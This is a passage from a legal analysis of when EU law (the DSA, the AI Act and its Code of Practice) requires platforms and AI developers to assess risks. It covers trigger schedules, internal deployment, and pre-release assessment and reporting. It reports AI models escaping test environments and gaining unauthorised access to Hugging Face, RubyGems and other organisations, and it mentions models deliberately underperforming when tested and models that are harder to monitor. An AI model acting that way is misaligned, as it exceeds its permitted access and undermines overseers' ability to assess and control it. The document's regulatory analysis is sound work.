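Here the company has a better case. If it plans to run a test for two weeks and then decide whether to launch at all, it can argue that it is experimenting, not deploying, and that an effect on so few people is not "critical" for the whole platform. But the DSA has no exemption for experiments, and even on the smallest platform the Commission can designate, 1% of users is 450,000 people.

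Whether a company should assess a feature before testing it should depend on how the harm spreads. When a reward scheme keeps people on their phones too long, the harm falls mostly on those who have the scheme, so a short test on adults might stay below the threshold. But the company should assess an image tool before the test, because the 450,000 testers could make pictures of people outside the test and show them to everyone. Article 34 requires assessments to be proportionate to the risks, so a small test with tight limits could need a much shorter document than the full launch.

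#### A policy change without new software

A platform that changes only its policies, for example by telling moderators to stop removing a certain kind of abuse, can probably wait until its next yearly assessment to assess the change. Such a change might raise the risks more than any new feature, but the rule for launches applies to functionalities, and an instruction to moderators is hard to describe as one. The rule for yearly assessments explicitly requires platforms to consider their moderation and terms of service, while the rule for launches does not mention moderation.

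This arguably defeats the purpose of the rule, and EU courts do give weight to a law's purpose. But they are also reluctant to let a regulator fine a company based on a meaning the company could hardly have found in the text. If lawmakers want to cover policy changes, they could add "or policies" to the clause.

But many policies come with software. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves more borderline posts online but limits how widely they spread. X treated this only as a way to reduce risk. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, objected that it could also increase risk, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). A company introducing such a policy today would need a system to find and demote the posts, and that system could well count as a functionality.

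### What is publicly known about ad hoc assessments

There seems to be no public count of ad hoc assessments, and the best-known examples are ones the Commission suspects TikTok and X never made. Outsiders should eventually learn more, because the Board states in its 2026 report that companies must publish the ad hoc reports they submitted during the yearly cycle, along with their other reports. But if a company on the August cycle assessed a feature in September 2025, the public might not see the report until the end of November 2026, 14 months later, when the feature could already be widely used or withdrawn.

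The auditors have added little guidance on this rule. Albert reviewed all 19 audits from the first year and found at least three that commented on it: those of AliExpress by KPMG, Booking.com by Deloitte and Google Search by EY. Each auditor recommended a clearer internal policy for deciding when a feature needs an ad hoc assessment. None of the three said that the company should have assessed a particular feature before launching it. To do so, they would have had to propose their own definition of "critical impact", because the Commission had not given them one.

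Albert objects that platforms largely set the standard by which auditors then judge them. That is a weakness, but the recommendation was sensible, because a company without a written trigger will tend to decide case by case whether a feature needs an assessment, under pressure from a launch date, and will have trouble showing later that it considered the question. An auditor could make such a policy more useful by checking how the company applied it to ten launches from the past year.

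Auditors may also give no opinion where one would be most useful. An industry group that includes several large audit firms advises members to withhold their opinion, in many cases, on duties the Commission is already investigating. TikTok's auditor did so in the first year for the articles on risk assessment and mitigation. FTI, which doesn't follow this advice, gave X negative opinions on parts of both articles. FTI could not verify whether X had kept the supporting documents for its assessments, so it reached no conclusion on that point. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations and then hired BDO, which follows the group's advice and gave no opinion on the duties under investigation.

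Record-keeping is essential for ad hoc assessments because the company has to show that it assessed the risks before the launch. A document without a reliable date is weak evidence of that.

### When the feature is an AI model

The DSA and the AI Act can both apply to a general-purpose AI model inside a designated platform, such as Grok. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, the DSA's risk rules cover models and AI systems that a company embeds in a very large online platform. The corresponding duties in the AI Act should then be presumed fulfilled, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover.

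For the most capable models, this lets a platform replace little of the AI Act's continuous assessment with the DSA's yearly one, because the two regimes focus on largely different risks. The DSA's list includes illegal content, fundamental rights, elections, public security, minors and people's well-being. The Code names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and harmful manipulation. Manipulation overlaps with the DSA's list, and some of the others might arguably fall under "public security". But an assessment of how a chatbot affects X's users is unlikely to reveal whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon.

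The presumption is also circular in the same way as the word "critical". Somebody has to assess a model to find out whether it poses significant risks outside the DSA, yet the presumption might seem to make that assessment unnecessary. A recital can guide the interpretation of a law but cannot create an exemption that its articles lack, and the articles of the AI Act contain no exemption for models on platforms.

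The most workable reading divides the schedules by stage and by risk. Take a platform company that trains its own model with systemic risk, builds it into the platform and also sells access to other businesses:

| Stage | DSA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No duty to assess the unfinished model | Duties already apply |
| Launch on the platform | Ad hoc assessment first, if a critical impact is likely | Presumed fulfilled only for risks that the DSA covers |
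| Later use on the platform | Yearly assessment, plus ad hoc ones for further critical functionalities | Duties continue for other significant risks |
| Sale to other businesses | No duty for use outside the platform | Duties apply in full |

So the DSA governs when the company must assess what the model does to the platform's users, and the AI Act governs the rest. The company can reuse much of its evidence, but it can't wait for the DSA's yearly date to examine a risk that appears during training. The case for the presumption is even weaker if a platform buys its model from another company, because the platform's report on its users is a poor substitute for the provider's work on the model.

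#### The 2026 amendments

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act include a ban on AI "nudification" tools, which took effect in the first week of December 2026, according to Vergnolle. For the images at the centre of the Grok case, the timing of a company's assessment now matters less, because no assessment can make a prohibited tool lawful. Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed a new rule when it had not yet enforced the existing one. The two rules serve different purposes, however, because a ban works only for harms that lawmakers already know about, while an assessment before launch might catch new ones.

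The Commission proposed the package in November 2025 and also sought to put the AI Office in charge of supervising AI systems inside designated platforms. Under the proposal, the DSA assessment would be the starting point, and the AI Office could investigate afterwards. The amendments did not change the DSA's launch clause, so companies still have to work with its undefined terms.

#### ChatGPT as a designated service

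ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to join the DSA's top tier in its own right, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. The duty to assess critical functionalities before launch will apply to OpenAI from January 2027. Anything it launches before then is exempt from that duty but must still be covered in its first full assessment. That may include advertising in ChatGPT, which OpenAI announced for Europe a few weeks before the designation. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect that OpenAI will have to cover its advertising system in that assessment.

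It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the rule will cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that the Commission regards it as a "hybrid service" because it searches the web for only some answers. The designation is based on the search function. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which would also bring it into the assessment, but the Commission has not decided whether it is one.

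Suppose OpenAI replaces the model behind ChatGPT in February 2027. The new model would choose and summarise sources differently for more than 100 million people. A critical impact on media pluralism or elections is therefore at least plausible, and OpenAI would be wise to do an ad hoc assessment before the switch. It would also have to assess the model separately under the AI Act, because it sells access to its models outside ChatGPT. Suppose instead that OpenAI keeps the model but adds a companion mode for lonely teenagers that never searches the web. The DSA would require an assessment before launch only if chat is a related system. Otherwise, its launch rule would cover a change in how ChatGPT ranks news sites but not the companion mode.

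## Assessment during development and internal use

Under the DSA, a platform must assess a critical functionality before launching it, but can wait until development is finished. The Commission reads the AI Act as requiring developers to assess systemic risk much earlier, while they are still training a model and months before anyone outside the company can use it.

### Where a model begins and ends

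The Act's recitals refer to a model's "lifecycle", but the Act does not define when a general-purpose model's lifecycle starts. The European Commission's guidelines set the start at the large pre-training run. Smaller experimental runs before that don't count. Any later work on the model by the developer, or by others on the developer's behalf, belongs to the same lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release. The Commission chose this broad definition because developers compress, merge and distil their models, which makes it hard to tell where one model stops and another starts.

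Suppose a company finishes a pre-training run in March, turns the result into a chatbot in May, releases a coding version in July and builds a version for its own researchers in September. The Commission treats all of these as one model, and the company must continuously assess that model's risks. A new pre-training run would produce a new model, even if the company sold it under the old name.

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's statement that the lifecycle lasts until the model's "retirement". The meaning of retirement is less clear when a company has withdrawn a model but still keeps it on its servers. The Code requires a developer to protect a model against theft until the developer has securely deleted the parameters or made them public, so withdrawing a model but keeping it stored does not end every duty.

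Article 55, which contains the actual duties, requires developers to evaluate their models, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity, and assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, release or use. It therefore covers risks from development, but it doesn't specify when developers must assess them, and it doesn't mention a lifecycle or continuous assessment. Recital 114 is more specific, calling for evaluations in particular before a model's first release, and for continuous assessment with measures along the entire lifecycle.

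The Commission's reading of Article 55 is the better one, even without the recital, because the article requires developers to mitigate risks as well as assess them. Once training is over, a developer can do nothing about the risk that someone steals a half-trained model or that it escapes from its test environment. A developer could argue that a recital cannot add a duty and that one thorough review just before release satisfies Article 55, but that review would come too late to mitigate these risks.

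Its starting point is slightly too early, though. The duties apply only once a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, and a model at the start of pre-training can't do anything yet. In the earlier example of a 100,000-chip cluster, the model passes the compute threshold after about three days, so the difference hardly matters, but with a tenth of the chips it would take a month.

### What continuous assessment involves

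The Commission accepts a mix of ongoing measures and more thorough ones carried out at regular intervals and before key decisions. The Code (Samwald et al.) turns this into a routine in which the developer runs lighter-touch evaluations at trigger points it set in advance, considers information about serious incidents and, after release, monitors how the model behaves and how people use it. If the results are worrying, the developer must broaden or deepen its assessment or carry out a full one.

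A lighter-touch evaluation can be an automated test that runs overnight. It need not meet the standards in the Code's third appendix, which include rules on how hard testers must try to bring out a model's full abilities. A low score is therefore only weak evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability, though a high score is good evidence that it has one.

Trigger points can depend on:

- time, such as every four weeks
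- training compute, such as every doubling
- the stage of development, such as the end of fine-tuning
- user access, such as the day staff start using the model
- inference compute, which is the computing power a model uses when it answers
- affordances, meaning the tools and permissions a model has, such as a web browser

These are examples, and the Code sets no minimum number or frequency. The developer must describe and justify its choices in its Framework, so a company that planned only two tests in a year would at least have to defend that plan to the AI Office.

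Assessment results can affect whether training continues. Under the Code, a developer may proceed with development, release or use only if it has found the risks acceptable. It must also act when it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable.

Monitoring after release draws on sources such as user feedback, bug bounties and public forums. The developer must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer", meaning no riskier than a model the developer can already treat as safe. The Code requires none of this before release. If a developer's staff use a model for six months before the public does, the developer must still run its trigger-point tests and consider incidents, but it has no equivalent duty to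 monitor that use. The gap is odd because the Code otherwise treats use as a possible source of risk.

### A trigger schedule for one training run

A developer might use the same 100,000 chips, which together perform about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day, for a 90-day pre-training run. It decides to test the model when training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, at each doubling after that, and whenever four weeks have passed without a test. It also plans tests for the period after pre-training.

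| When | Trigger | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | Model passes the threshold | 1 × 10^25 |
| Day 6 | Compute doubles | 2 × 10^25 |
| Day 12 | Compute doubles | 4 × 10^25 |
| Day 23 | Compute doubles | 8 × 10^25 |
| Day 46 | Compute doubles | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| Day 74 | Four weeks since the last test | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| Day 90 | Pre-training ends | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| Later | Fine-tuning ends | |
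| Later | Staff get access | |
| Later | Model gets a browser or other new tools | |
| Later | Model may use ten times more compute per task | |

Testing at each doubling of compute makes sense because a model's abilities tend to grow with the proportional increase in compute, not the absolute increase. But the doublings get further apart as training continues. Without the four-week rule, the developer would not test the model between day 46 and day 90, while training used another 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, 15 times the legal threshold.

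Now suppose the developer's Framework treats the risk of cyberattacks as unacceptable without stronger safeguards once a model solves 50% of a set of hacking tasks. To leave a margin, the developer starts a full assessment of that risk at 35%. The model scores 21% on day 46 and 38% on day 74, which triggers the full assessment. If the score keeps rising at the same rate, it will reach about 48% by day 90, and fine-tuning will probably push it over 50%. Because the developer can foresee this, it must prepare the safeguards or stop before the model reaches 50%.

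The developer can test a saved copy of the model while training continues, but the results will always be slightly out of date. If the test takes three days, the model will have been trained with another 10^25 FLOP by the time the results are ready. A more serious problem with testing early is that a model that has only been pre-trained is often bad at following instructions, so an automated test may underestimate its capabilities. A short round of fine-tuning on the saved copy would help, though the Code doesn't explicitly call for one at this stage.

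### A model that never leaves the company

Most of this makes sense for a model that the developer plans to release. It is much less certain that the Act covers a model that only the developer's staff use. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) defines internal deployment as making a model available only within the company that developed it. The research group considers autonomous AI research one of the most consequential and potentially concerning uses of internally deployed models.

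The conflict in the law runs as follows:

1. Article 55 applies only to general-purpose AI models, specifically those with systemic risk.
2. Article 3(63) excludes from that category models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".
3. A model in training, or one that only the company's researchers use, seems to fit this exclusion, so Article 55 should not apply to it.
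4. Yet Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission of a model before training ends if it can tell that the model will cross the threshold, and Article 55 covers risks from development.
5. Developers that sign the Code also promise to assess their models during development and use.

The guidelines quote the exclusion and then set out the lifecycle a few pages later, without explaining how the two fit together.

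#### The case for covering internal models

Supporters of coverage can argue that a broad exclusion would defeat other parts of the Act. If no model counted as a general-purpose model before release, developers would have nothing to notify during training, and the words "will be met" in Article 52 would be pointless. This argument is strong for models on their way to the market but weaker for models that a company never intends to release, because Article 52 could merely require advance notice of a future product. Recital 112 supports that narrower reading, since it stresses models whose developers plan to publish them openly.

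Another argument rests on recital 97, which describes the exclusion as covering models used before release for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. If a company's engineers also use an internal model to run its customer service or maintain its products, research is not the sole purpose. The same recital states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies can't assume a model is out of scope because it stays in-house, and notes that AI companies themselves describe their systems as heavily involved in AI research. A developer would reply that using AI for AI research is still research. The recital's wording gives that reply some support, although Apollo Research worries most about this use.

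The Commission goes further in its guidelines, treating a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The law firm Weil tells clients that the Act generally does not cover purely internal models, but recognises both exceptions. These exceptions could matter a great deal for a company whose unreleased model writes the software behind its chatbot.

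But the Act defines placing on the market as the first *supply* of a model for distribution or use in the EU. A company that uses its own model internally does not supply it to anyone, and if the staff using it are in California, the link to the EU market is weak. The Commission may have interpreted the definition too broadly.

A simpler argument applies to many internal models. If an internal version comes from the same pre-training run as a model that the company already sells, the Commission regards both as one model, which is already on the market. The exclusion for research before release then no longer applies. A developer could object that this definition of a model appears only in non-binding guidelines. But the same definition spares developers a new notification and a new set of documents for every version, so they are poorly placed to reject it here.

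#### The case against

The best argument against coverage is Article 2(8), which excludes from the whole Act research, testing and development activity on AI models before their release. Unlike recital 97, Article 2(8) is binding and doesn't contain the words "sole purpose". It makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. If a model breaks out of a test and reaches real computers, but its developer never meant it to leave the laboratory, the developer was not conducting such a trial.

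Article 2(6) also excludes models built and put into service solely for *scientific* research and development. This exclusion is less useful to a frontier AI company, whose research usually feeds into products. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) tests both exclusions against four possible routes to coverage under Article 2(1), paying particular attention to the complexity of the scientific research exception.

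Opponents can also rely on the Act's definition of a provider as someone who develops a model *and* places it on the market. A company that has released other models is the provider of those models, but not obviously of one it keeps to itself. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that incidents with unreleased models are hard to fit into the Act because it is product legislation built around concepts such as placing on the market.

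#### Where this leaves different models

The arguments point to different answers for different models.

| Model | Do the duties apply? |
|---|---|
| Internal version of a model already on the market | Yes, if courts accept the Commission's definition of a model |
| New model in training for release | Probably, and the duty to notify is clearest |
| Unreleased model that is essential to the company's products | Yes in the Commission's view, but open to challenge |
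| Unreleased model used only for research | Probably not |

Even if Article 2(8) protects the training phase, the developer of a new model will find it hard to avoid the duties. Once it releases the model, it must justify how it handled the risks, and under the Code it must describe how it has already used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models. A developer that kept no records during training would have little to include in that description.

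The last row shows a gap in the Act. A company could train its most capable model, use it to run thousands of research agents and never sell it, and the Act might impose no duty to assess it. Some companies review models before their staff may use them, but under their own policies. Lawmakers could close the gap by applying Article 55 to any model above the threshold that a company uses for more than testing, whether or not it releases the model.

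### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, which Andrš quotes, OpenAI said that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role". Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies.

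OpenAI describes the research model as "internal-only", which seems to place it in the last row of the table, but other facts could change that. If the model came from the same pre-training run as one of OpenAI's products, the Commission can treat it as part of a model already on the market. If OpenAI's staff also relied on it to run those products, the Commission can argue that research was not its only use. If neither is true and OpenAI never planned to release it, the company has a good defence.

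That defence covers only the research model. "Broadest" implies that at least one other model had a smaller role. If OpenAI had already released that other model, the exclusion for testing before release can't apply to it, and OpenAI had to assess the risks of how it used the model.

The Code also applies indirectly to the incident. A signatory must reassess its Framework after serious incidents or near misses that involve its own or similar models and are likely to indicate that at least one of its models poses unacceptable risks. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code. OpenAI may therefore have to ask whether its released models could do what the research model did, even if the research model is outside the Act. OpenAI would then have to learn from the break-in, but this doesn't mean that it had to assess the research model beforehand.

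Early reporting on both OpenAI and the Commission suggests that the Act covers models under test. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to the outlet's earlier report that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. The notification is weak evidence of OpenAI's view, since under the Code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a cautious company would report whether or not the Act applied. The Commission's position is stronger evidence. According to Soares, it has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report under the Act about an incident in May, when the company's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software package distribution service. The Commission evidently thinks that at least some duties apply to models under test.

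A good trigger schedule might have helped. The incidents happened during testing, and Google's was a test of hacking skills, which developers are expected to measure under the Code. Such a test is itself a risky use of the model, because it gives the model difficult targets and tools to attack them. A developer that sets a trigger for new affordances should apply it to its own test environments. Before starting a large test, it should also check what the model could do if the barriers failed. The Code allows this but doesn't clearly require it.

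### The Commission's response

The Commission's first formal requests in August already covered some of this. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission asked about external evaluation, monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't escape.

On 9 October the Commission convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on loss of control, self-improving AI systems, and how well developers can monitor their models, according to the European Commission's page on the panel. The same day, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented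 the inquiry as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission later asked for more details: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The question about effects in the EU also matters legally, because harm to people there would strengthen the argument that an internal model falls within the Act.

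On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. They could open in December or be delayed until January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources acknowledged that the Act exempts research, but thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The reported plans do not include Google.

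If the Commission bases its case on that theory alone, it will have to overcome Article 2(8), and it could lose. Its case would be stronger if it could show that a released model took part, that an internal model shared its pre-training run with a released one, or that a company failed to report an incident. Such a narrower case might succeed without settling whether the Act covers a model that is never released.

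The Commission would also need a suitable remedy. It can restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market, but these measures don't affect a model that was never on that market, though a fine would still hurt its developer. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should clarify which safeguards they could require, possibly including limits on internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems. He also warned that a developer can respond to a case about one model by shutting it down and switching to another. By January, about six months will have passed since OpenAI disclosed the break-in, twice the length of the 90-day training run in the example above.

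## The full assessment before a model is placed on the market

Before a signatory of the Code first places a model on the market, it must complete a full assessment, not just the quick tests it runs during training, and conclude that the risks are acceptable. It must also explain to the AI Office, in a document called a Model Report, why it finds the risks acceptable, but it can send the full report up to three weeks after the release. A developer that has not signed the Code can follow a different schedule, but the European Commission expects it to explain how its measures comply with the AI Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's.

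### What counts as placing on the market

Under the AI Act, a developer places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The Commission's examples include offering the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software use it, uploading the model to a public repository, and building it into a chatbot. These examples are only a guide, because the Commission wants to judge each case on its facts.

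The full assessment is required before a model is first placed on the market. The Commission counts all versions from one pre-training run as one model, so the rules on updates apply to later versions instead.

#### A limited preview

Developers often let a small group try a model before the launch. The Commission's examples don't cover previews, so whether one counts as placing the model on the market depends on who is in the group and why. If 50 European companies use the model free of charge in their own work and send back comments, the developer has probably placed it on the market. The definition has no minimum number of users, and calling the release a "beta" doesn't affect whether it applies.

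Nor can the developer rely on the Act's exclusion for testing before release if the preview itself puts the model on the market.

Giving outside safety evaluators access to a model does not count as placing it on the market, because they examine it for the developer and don't use it for their own business. The Code also requires outside evaluations before a model is placed on the market, and no developer could comply if giving evaluators access counted as placing it on the market.

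#### An API for chosen customers

Giving only selected customers access to a model through an API still counts as placing it on the market, because the definition does not require an offer to the public. One of the Commission's examples is copying a model onto a single customer's own infrastructure. A developer with a private contract to supply one bank must therefore finish the full assessment before the bank gets access.

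Restricting access can still make the assessment easier to pass. The Code's examples of safety measures include limiting an API to vetted users and widening access gradually. A developer might reasonably find the risks acceptable for 20 vetted customers but not for everyone. It would then have to reassess the model before opening it to the public, because its first conclusion depended on the vetting.

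#### A release outside the EU first

A developer that launches a model in the United States in March and in the EU in June has until June to finish the full assessment, unless someone else brings the model to the EU earlier. If an American company builds the model into a travel app and offers the app in Spain in April, the Commission's view is that the model is then on the EU market and its original developer is responsible for it. The assessment is therefore due in April, even though the developer has not yet launched the model in the EU itself.

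The developer can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally excluding distribution and use in the EU, including use in products meant for the EU. If the app company brings the model to the EU anyway, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. The company would then have to assess a model that it did not train and perhaps cannot inspect, which should deter most companies. For this to work, the developer needs the exclusion in its contracts from the first day of the American launch.

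Launching the model outside Europe first gives the developer three months of evidence from real use before it decides whether to launch in Europe. This doesn't fully protect Europeans in the meantime, since a hacker who uses the model in America can attack a hospital in Europe.

#### Downloadable weights

A developer places a model on the market when it first uploads the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) to a public repository for download in the EU. The developer is the provider even if another company runs the repository. A free model still counts as placed on the market, and the Act's exemptions for open-source models do not extend to models with systemic risk. A university that published a model outside any commercial activity might fall outside the definition, but few universities can afford to train a model with 10^25 FLOP.

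The timing of the assessment matters most for open-weight releases, because a developer can close an API within hours but can't retrieve weights that thousands of people have downloaded. If someone steals a model's weights and publishes them, the developer has not placed the model on the market, because it has not supplied the model to anyone. Under the Code, it must instead report the breach to the AI Office within five days of learning of it.

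### The four steps

Samwald and colleagues set out the full assessment in four steps:

1. **Identify the risks.** The developer looks for systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must always include the Code's four named risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could come about.
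2. **Analyse them.** The developer gathers background evidence such as incident records, tests the model, works out the routes to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. The estimate may be a number or a rating such as "moderate".
3. **Decide whether they are acceptable.** The developer applies the criteria in its Framework to each risk and to the overall risk.
4. **Reduce the risks and repeat.** If the risks are not acceptable, the developer adds safeguards and starts again from the first step.

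In the second step, the developer must try at least as hard to bring out the model's abilities as the attackers in its scenarios would. If a scenario involves a criminal gang that connects the model to its own hacking tools, a test in a plain chat window would understate the risk. The developer must also guard against the model deliberately performing badly when it detects a test. If the decision depends on safeguards, the developer must test whether people can get round them.

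The developer can reuse earlier results that are still appropriate for the model. A quick test from the middle of training will rarely qualify, because the model has changed since then and the test did not have to meet the standards for the full assessment.

The Code also makes monitoring after release part of the analysis, but a developer cannot do this for a model it has not yet released. It can use what it knows about similar models, though its estimate of how people will misuse the new one remains a forecast.

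### A margin for what the tests miss

For each of the four named risks, the developer's Framework must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin, so being just below a tier is not enough. The margin must allow for capability gains after the assessment, flaws in the tests and safeguards that fail.

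The Code gives no formula or minimum size for the margin. In the earlier example, the developer needed stronger safeguards once a model solved 50% of a set of hacking tasks. Suppose another of its models scores 44% in the final tests. The developer's past models gained about 5 percentage points in the months after release, as users found better tools and prompts. Outside testers usually got 4 points more out of a model than the developer's own staff did. If the developer adds these two figures, the margin is 9 points and the practical limit falls to 41%. The new model is over that limit and needs the stronger safeguards, although it has not solved half the tasks in any test.

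This sensibly answers the complaint that a test before release measures the model only as it was at that time. But past gains are a poor guide when someone finds a new technique, and a developer that wants to release its model has a reason to choose a small margin. The AI Office can challenge that choice later, because the Model Report must give details of the margin. The report must also name the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's argument would no longer hold, which here would include a gain of more than 5 points after release.

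If the risks are not acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the developer to withhold the model or restrict its release as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again before proceeding. However, the developer writes the criteria, runs most of the tests and makes the decision.

The Code tries to limit the conflict of interest inside the company. A larger developer can meet the Code's rules on responsibilities partly by making one senior executive, who does not also run research or products, responsible for monitoring risk. That should make it easier for the executive to object to a release, though the heads of research and products will usually answer to the same chief executive.

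### How long testing and reporting may take

The Code requires developers to give their evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. It describes at least 20 business days as "appropriate for most" systemic risks and evaluation methods. This is a guideline, so a developer could justify a shorter period for a simple, familiar test, and a new method might need longer. Different teams can test for different risks at the same time.

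The wording does not guarantee 20 days with the version that the developer will release. Because designing and debugging tests count towards the period, a team could spend three weeks preparing them on an earlier version and one week running them on the final one. That may be fine if the two versions are very similar, but if the last round of fine-tuning changed the model a lot, the team would have only that last week to find out how.

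The same standard applies to outside evaluators, although it doesn't determine how much time they actually get. The developer must involve them unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer, or the developer searches early and still cannot find qualified evaluators. A public call open for 20 business days can serve as that search. Evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience in testing models and adequate information security, which rules out many applicants.

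If no suitable outside evaluator comes forward, the developer can still release the model, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. This should normally mean a wider safety margin. The European Commission has promised to consider, when enforcing the rules, that outside evaluation is still developing. Both measures are reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but they mean that a developer faces few consequences for a half-hearted search.

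The developer must send the Model Report to the AI Office by the time it places the model on the market. The report may be up to 15 business days late if the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer sends an interim report without delay.

The interim report must contain:

- the developer's reasons for finding the risks acceptable, including the safety margin
- the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
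- how the company made its decision
- anything about the model that changes the wider risk landscape, such as a new training technique or reasoning that humans find harder to read

It does not have to include the test results, samples of the model's answers, the full description of the safeguards or outside evaluators' reports. The Office therefore learns what the developer concluded and why, but may have to wait three weeks for most of the evidence.

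The delay applies only to the report, so the developer cannot use the extra weeks to finish the assessment. Under the Code's literal wording, signatories also promise to *create* the Model Report before release and may delay only giving it to the Office. A developer that followed this wording would hardly need the extra time, but in practice companies will probably use it to finish writing and approving the report.

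### A release calendar

The calendar below counts from release day. Assuming no public holidays, 20 business days take 28 calendar days and 15 take 21. The two weeks for choosing evaluators and arranging secure access are an estimate, since the Code sets no period for this.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| −70 | Public call for outside evaluators opens, if the developer needs one |
| −42 | Call closes, and the developer chooses evaluators and arranges access |
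| −28 | Testing begins |
| −14 | Last day to confirm the Framework |
| 0 | Assessment is complete and the model is released; Model Report or interim report is due |
| About +21 | Full Model Report is due if the developer delayed it |

A developer that already has its evaluators can start on day −28. One that has to search for them needs to start about six weeks earlier, but this delays the release only if the developer waits for a finished model before it starts looking. If fine-tuning takes 30 days, pre-training ends on about day −58, so the developer can open the call for evaluators during the last two weeks of pre-training.

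Starting on day −28 also leaves no time to fix problems that the tests reveal. Suppose the tests end the day before the planned release and show that the risk of cyberattacks is too high. The developer spends two weeks building a better safeguard and then needs another 20 business days to test it. It can reuse its results for the other risks, but the release is still delayed by six weeks. A company that has already announced a launch date will be strongly tempted to decide that the original safeguards were good enough, so a sensible developer would allow several spare weeks or announce the date only after the tests.

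### Why no regulator approves the release

The developer does not have to wait for the AI Office's permission at any point in this calendar. The Office can ask questions and use its enforcement powers, which include evaluating a model itself, but it may not see the full report until after the release. If the report arrives on day +21 and the Office takes four weeks to study it, the model will have been on the market for seven weeks before the Office can raise well-informed objections.

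#### How the deadline moved

Successive drafts of the Code gave developers more time to submit their reports. Some developers had worried that submitting a report before release would amount to asking for approval, so the second draft, from December 2024, made the report due at release and only encouraged developers to share it two weeks earlier. The final version, from July 2025, dropped this encouragement and added the possible delay of 15 business days.

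The duty to assess the model before release did not change in the same way. In March 2025, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) still committed developers to assessing risks "in particular before making the model available on the market". The final Code keeps that order, but the AI Office could expect to see the result perhaps three weeks after release instead of perhaps two weeks before it.

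The drafters also loosened two related rules. Under the second draft, a developer would have had to assess a model and document the results before deploying it internally, whereas the final Code requires the full assessment only before the model goes on the market. The second draft also proposed, as a possible measure of success, that developers publish their Model Reports within five days of release. The final Code requires a published summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and sets no deadline.

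#### The reasons for the design

One reason is that the AI Act has no approval step for general-purpose models, and a voluntary code that explains how to comply with the Act could hardly add one.

The AI Office would also struggle to run an approval system. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting of the Code warned in 2025 that the Office had too few staff. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and assumed the Code would cover only 5 to 15 developers. If 15 developers each released four models a year, the Office would have to judge more than one a week. It would either delay harmless models or approve dangerous ones without reading the reports properly.

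An approval based on outside evaluators' tests of an AI model might mean little, because the Commission itself expects their methods to be inconsistent at first. A developer could also use the approval as a defence when something later went wrong. Supporters of approval can point out that regulators check medicines before companies may sell them, but a medicines regulator can compare a drug with established standards of evidence.

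#### The objections

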